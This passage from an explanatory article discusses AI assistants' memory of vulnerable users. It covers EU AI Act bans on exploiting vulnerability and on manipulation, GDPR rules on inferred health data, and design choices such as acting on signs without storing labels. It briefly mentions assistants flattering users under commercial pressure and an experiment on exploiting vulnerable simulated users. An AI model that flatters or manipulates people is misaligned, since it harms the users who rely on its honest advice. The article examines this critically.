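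The Scholarly Kitchen recommends letting users see, edit and switch off the memories behind an answer, and keeping preferences about tone, length and format separate from the user's beliefs and past conclusions. Users can also ask an important question in both a normal chat and a temporary one, which doesn't use memory, and compare the answers. If only the temporary chat mentions the rent, the memory is making the normal chat's answer worse.

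### What European law forbids

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. It covers only systems that materially distort the person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The distortion can be the system's objective or its effect, so a developer could be liable even if it didn't intend its model to learn to exploit people.

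The short list of vulnerabilities would cover a child or someone in severe poverty, and a lasting mental illness can count as a disability. It omits recent grief, loneliness and gullibility, so many of the simulated users in Williams and colleagues' experiment would fall outside this ban. A related ban on purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques protects everyone, but it also requires significant harm. Neither ban stops an assistant from flattering the founder in ways that do only minor harm.

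The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is more relevant to profiling. Article 9 prohibits companies from processing data concerning someone's health unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. The EU's highest court has interpreted health data broadly. In a 2023 case about Meta, it held that the prohibition applies whether or not the information is correct. In a 2024 case about an online pharmacy, it treated customers' orders as health data even though it was only probable that the medicines were for them. A stored note that a user is probably manic would almost certainly count as health data, even if the guess is poor.

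The GDPR also gives people the right to see the personal data a company holds about them and to have errors corrected, although a guess that someone is manic is hard to disprove. The European Commission proposed amendments to both laws in November 2025, so product designers should check the details against the current consolidated texts.

### The case for noticing anyway

An assistant that ignored signs of vulnerability would avoid many of these problems, but that is also a choice. If the elated person says they haven't slept for two nights and asks for a flight tomorrow, an assistant that just lists the flights is treating the lack of sleep as irrelevant. A person who read the same message and said nothing about it would be expected to explain why. Ignoring the signs wouldn't remove the commercial pressure either, since an assistant can flatter everyone without knowing anything about them.

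An assistant can also act on what it notices without recording it. If a user mentions two sleepless nights, the assistant can suggest sleeping before booking without saving a note about mania. Then there is no label for a hacker to find or to affect replies a month later. The company may still store the conversation, and the GDPR still covers a guess about someone's health, even an unrecorded one, because it counts using data as processing.

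Forgetting can also harm users. Someone with an ulcer would want the assistant to remember it before recommending a fast. The user volunteered that fact, though, so the assistant can ask whether to remember it for next time. It could ask the same about a bad month or a manic episode, once the person is well enough to decide.
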